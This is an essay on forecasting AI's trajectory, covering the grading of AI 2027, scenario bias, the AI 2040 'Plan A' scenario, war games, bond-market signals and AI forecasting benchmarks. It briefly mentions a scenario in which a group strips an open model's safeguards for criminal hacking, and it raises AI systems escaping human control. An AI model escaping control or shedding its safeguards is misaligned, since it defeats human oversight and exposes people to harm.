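In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on the software-repair benchmark were far behind. The co-authors had expected them to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model got 74.5. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals,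 but the real lead was two months at most.

In the scenario, the intelligence explosion begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and finishes at the end of that year. At the graded pace of 65 per cent of the scenario's, those 21 months of progress would take 32, so the explosion would begin in late 2027 and finish in the middle of 2029.

But the 65 per cent depends on how the graders averaged the scores. They gave each category equal weight because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised the median to 84 per cent and moved the projected end of the explosion about a year earlier, to mid-2028. The score for time horizons depends on which of the group's predictions is graded. Progress matched the pace in a central run of the group's model but was only 66 per cent of the pace in its published graph, which contained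 an error. A strict grader would use the published graph despite the error.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as its central figure. Some of the improvement may come from a change of method, because the project dropped older predictions, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 that had gone badly. One of the remaining measures, how much AI speeds up research, is itself an estimate. A grader explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this measure scored low mostly because the group had changed its mind about how much AI was helping in the first place.

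Progress at 75 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted is still very fast, and the scenario deserves credit because most forecasters in early 2025 would have called it wild. Its political predictions did worse. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership begins to merge the country's AI companies into one national project, which the AI Futures Project concedes does not seem to have happened. The group's largest error on the numerical predictions was about public attention to AI, though it suspects it chose the wrong survey to measure that.

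These grades all cover the period that was easiest to forecast. *AI 2027* said at the outset that its forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extended straight-line trends. After that, it expected AI to speed up its own development, so progress would no longer follow those trends. It said the final leap in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) likewise marks Aschenbrenner's forecasts of an intelligence explosion and of superintelligence in the 2030s as "pending".

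In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He foresaw that models would reason step by step before answering, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The chip restrictions came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The flood of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

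Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of Kokotajlo's forecast, but it was still impressive. However, many people make bold predictions about AI, and the ones who turn out to be right get remembered. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts by named people, several of the boldest failed. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was graded "mostly false". Kokotajlo's record is better evidence than one lucky guess because he made many specific claims, but it covers only one person over five fairly orderly years.

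### Why detail persuades

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The first group's typical answer was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent.

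An invasion and a break in diplomatic relations can't be more likely than a break in relations alone, because every future that contains both events contains the break. But the invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes it easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for probability.

A good scenario makes its events seem more likely than they are. In *AI 2027*, each event has a cause in the events before it, and the reader can picture the people making the decisions. By the time the Chinese leader commits to a national AI project, his advisers have warned him and his companies have fallen behind, so the decision feels nearly inevitable. But each added cause is one more thing that has to happen for the scenario to come true. A reader can guard against this effect by asking how likely the ending would seem without the story, and how many other stories lead to the same ending.

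### Stories about the 2030s

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its second long scenario, which covers the years to 2040. The group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the world starts on a path to superintelligence in 2030, and the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as good as the best human experts, and use billions of copies of it to work on controlling smarter AI. They can't wait for ever, because the group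 behind the plan assumes that China would cheat as much as it could, and calculates that the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than ten years to produce a separate intelligence explosion.

On the scenario's slow path, governments have to cap growth at one doubling of the economy a year, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The fastest doubling so far took 15 years. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend from the AI economy. Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than technology because people would still think at their usual speed, but he expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt".

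The scenario is useful because it describes what its authors think a good 2030s would look like, and even that decade would be the most volatile ever, measured by speed. It is a poor guide to what will happen, partly because it assumes that America makes only wise decisions. Its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even then. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. A reader of the announcement also noticed that it leaves out a government takeover of the American AI companies, which would have plenty of political appeal.

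A convincing scenario in which the 2030s are much slower would be just as easy to write. AI might become superhuman at short research tasks by 2028, only for progress to be held up by expensive experiments. People would still choose companies' strategies in the early 2030s, and the world economy might grow by 5 per cent a year. This scenario doesn't require an unlikely treaty, but it does require AI to stay poor at long, vague projects for years after mastering short ones, and the author would have to explain why nobody finds a way round the problem.

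Writing several scenarios at once makes it harder for readers to become attached to one. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research speeds up AI progress and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", for example, AI developers run short of good data, and a leading company makes one last enormous training run. In one ending, the results are disappointing, the stock market falls and society gets time to adjust. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of hacking.

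CFG wants officials to test policies against all ten endings and keep the ones that hold up. This is sensible and doesn't require knowing which ending is likely. The scenarios are much less useful for forecasting. "Plateau" assumes that progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which is already wrong. Its endings also stop in 2029, so the scenarios don't cover the 2030s.

### War games

In a war game, people play governments, armies or companies, and organisers decide what follows from their choices. Shahar Avin and other researchers have run *Intelligence Rising*, a war game about competition to develop AI, since the early 2020s. After 43 games, its facilitators reported that races between players tended to be destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. The AI Futures Project's exercises start later in AI's development, when superintelligence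 is already close.

Games are good at uncovering moves that a lone author would miss, because the other players are trying to win. The US Naval War College played out a war against Japan many times between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, said after the war that only the kamikaze attacks had surprised him. But the college had played so many different wars that he could hardly have used its games to predict which one was coming.

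In a wargame, the organisers' judgement can matter more than the players' choices. According to the Japanese officer Mitsuo Fuchida, in a game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American bombers sank two Japanese aircraft carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who ran the game, reduced the number of hits and later let one of the sunken carriers return. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. Organisers of an AI game have even more freedom, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so they have to make it up.

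Counting outcomes in war games wouldn't produce a reliable probability even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders. If the true chance of a great-power war were 5 per cent, there would be a 28 per cent chance of seeing no war in 25 independent games. If it were 1 per cent, there would be a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Games with the same rules and organisers aren't independent, so running more of them helps less than it would if they were.

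For the 2030s, organisers could learn more from games by changing one thing at a time. For instance, they could run the same crisis with and without a hotline between the two governments and see whether players behave differently. This would give some evidence about the effect of hotlines, but not about how often such crises will occur.

### What markets could show

Market prices should be harder to dismiss than forecasters' opinions because investors risk money rather than reputation. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and even less if they expect to die soon. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

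A small calculation shows how large the effect might be and why it is hard to interpret. Assume that consumption normally grows by 2 per cent a year, that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The price of a safe bond that pays 1 in ten years is then

P = e<sup>−0.1</sup> × average of (C<sub>0</sub>/C<sub>10</sub>)

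where C<sub>0</sub> is consumption now, C<sub>10</sub> is consumption in ten years, and futures in which everyone is dead count as zero. The yearly interest rate is −ln(P)/10. In the table, whatever probability remains goes to normal growth. The 36 per cent fall matches the average collapse in output that Barro and Ursúa found for the Second World War.

| What investors expect over ten years | Interest rate after inflation |
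|---|---|
| Normal growth | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of growth of 30% a year | 4.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction | 4.1% |
| 10% chance that consumption falls by 36% | 2.1% |
| 10% chance of the boom and 10% chance of the fall | 3.0% |

Expecting an enormous boom raises interest rates, and expecting the end of humanity has almost the same effect. Expecting a war or depression lowers them, because people save more when they are afraid. If investors gave the boom and the war or depression a 10 per cent chance each, interest rates would stay the same, even though the next decade might be the most volatile in history.

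The evidence so far doesn't point to a boom. In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have become less confident of very fast growth or less worried about extinction, or yields may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

An option can pay out if share prices move a long way, so its price reflects how large a swing investors expect, even when they disagree about the direction. But most options traded on exchanges expire within a few years, so their prices don't cover much of the 2030s.

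Markets are bad at pricing the worst outcomes because investors who predict them correctly may be unable to profit. An investor who predicts extinction gains nothing, except perhaps by borrowing and spending beforehand. One who predicts a great war may find that the exchange has closed or the other party has gone bankrupt. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914 and didn't reopen until January. London bond prices had hardly reacted to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June and fell sharply only in the last days of July, so they gave no more than about a week's warning.

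### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts by searching for news, looking up how often similar events have happened, and combining several attempts into a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark, ForecastBench, that asks people and models about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers during training. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. Newer models have probably closed much of the gap since those scores were published.

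The questions AI forecasters practise on usually settle within days or months, and many are about whether a price, a temperature or a count will be higher on a certain date. A forecaster can learn from its mistakes on thousands of these questions, but it would have far less practice at forecasting whole decades. Developers could train a model only on text written before 1990 and test its forecasts of the following ten years. Even if they repeated this with other start dates, they would have only a few decades to test it on, none of which contained an intelligence explosion.

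Averaging forecasts may also help less when the forecasters are AIs. Averaging many people's forecasts works because their errors partly cancel out, as Tetlock and colleagues explain. But a thousand copies of one model, or several models trained on much the same text, could all be wrong in the same way. If the question is whether AI systems will escape human control, an AI forecaster may have the same flaws as the systems it is judging.

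Plan A depends heavily on AI forecasters. In Alexander's account, much of the political will for the plan comes from trustworthy AI advisers convincing voters and politicians that its policies will work. The advisers could earn that trust by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within a year, but no one would know until 2040 whether they deserved it on a question about 2040.

AI's main advantage for now is that it can answer far more questions than people can and update its answers every day. A government could ask how likely it is that a particular company will automate most of its research within six months, or that a rival country will move its missiles if that happens, and track how the probabilities change. This would give more warning than a yearly survey of experts, as long as someone checked the six-month forecasts when they came due.
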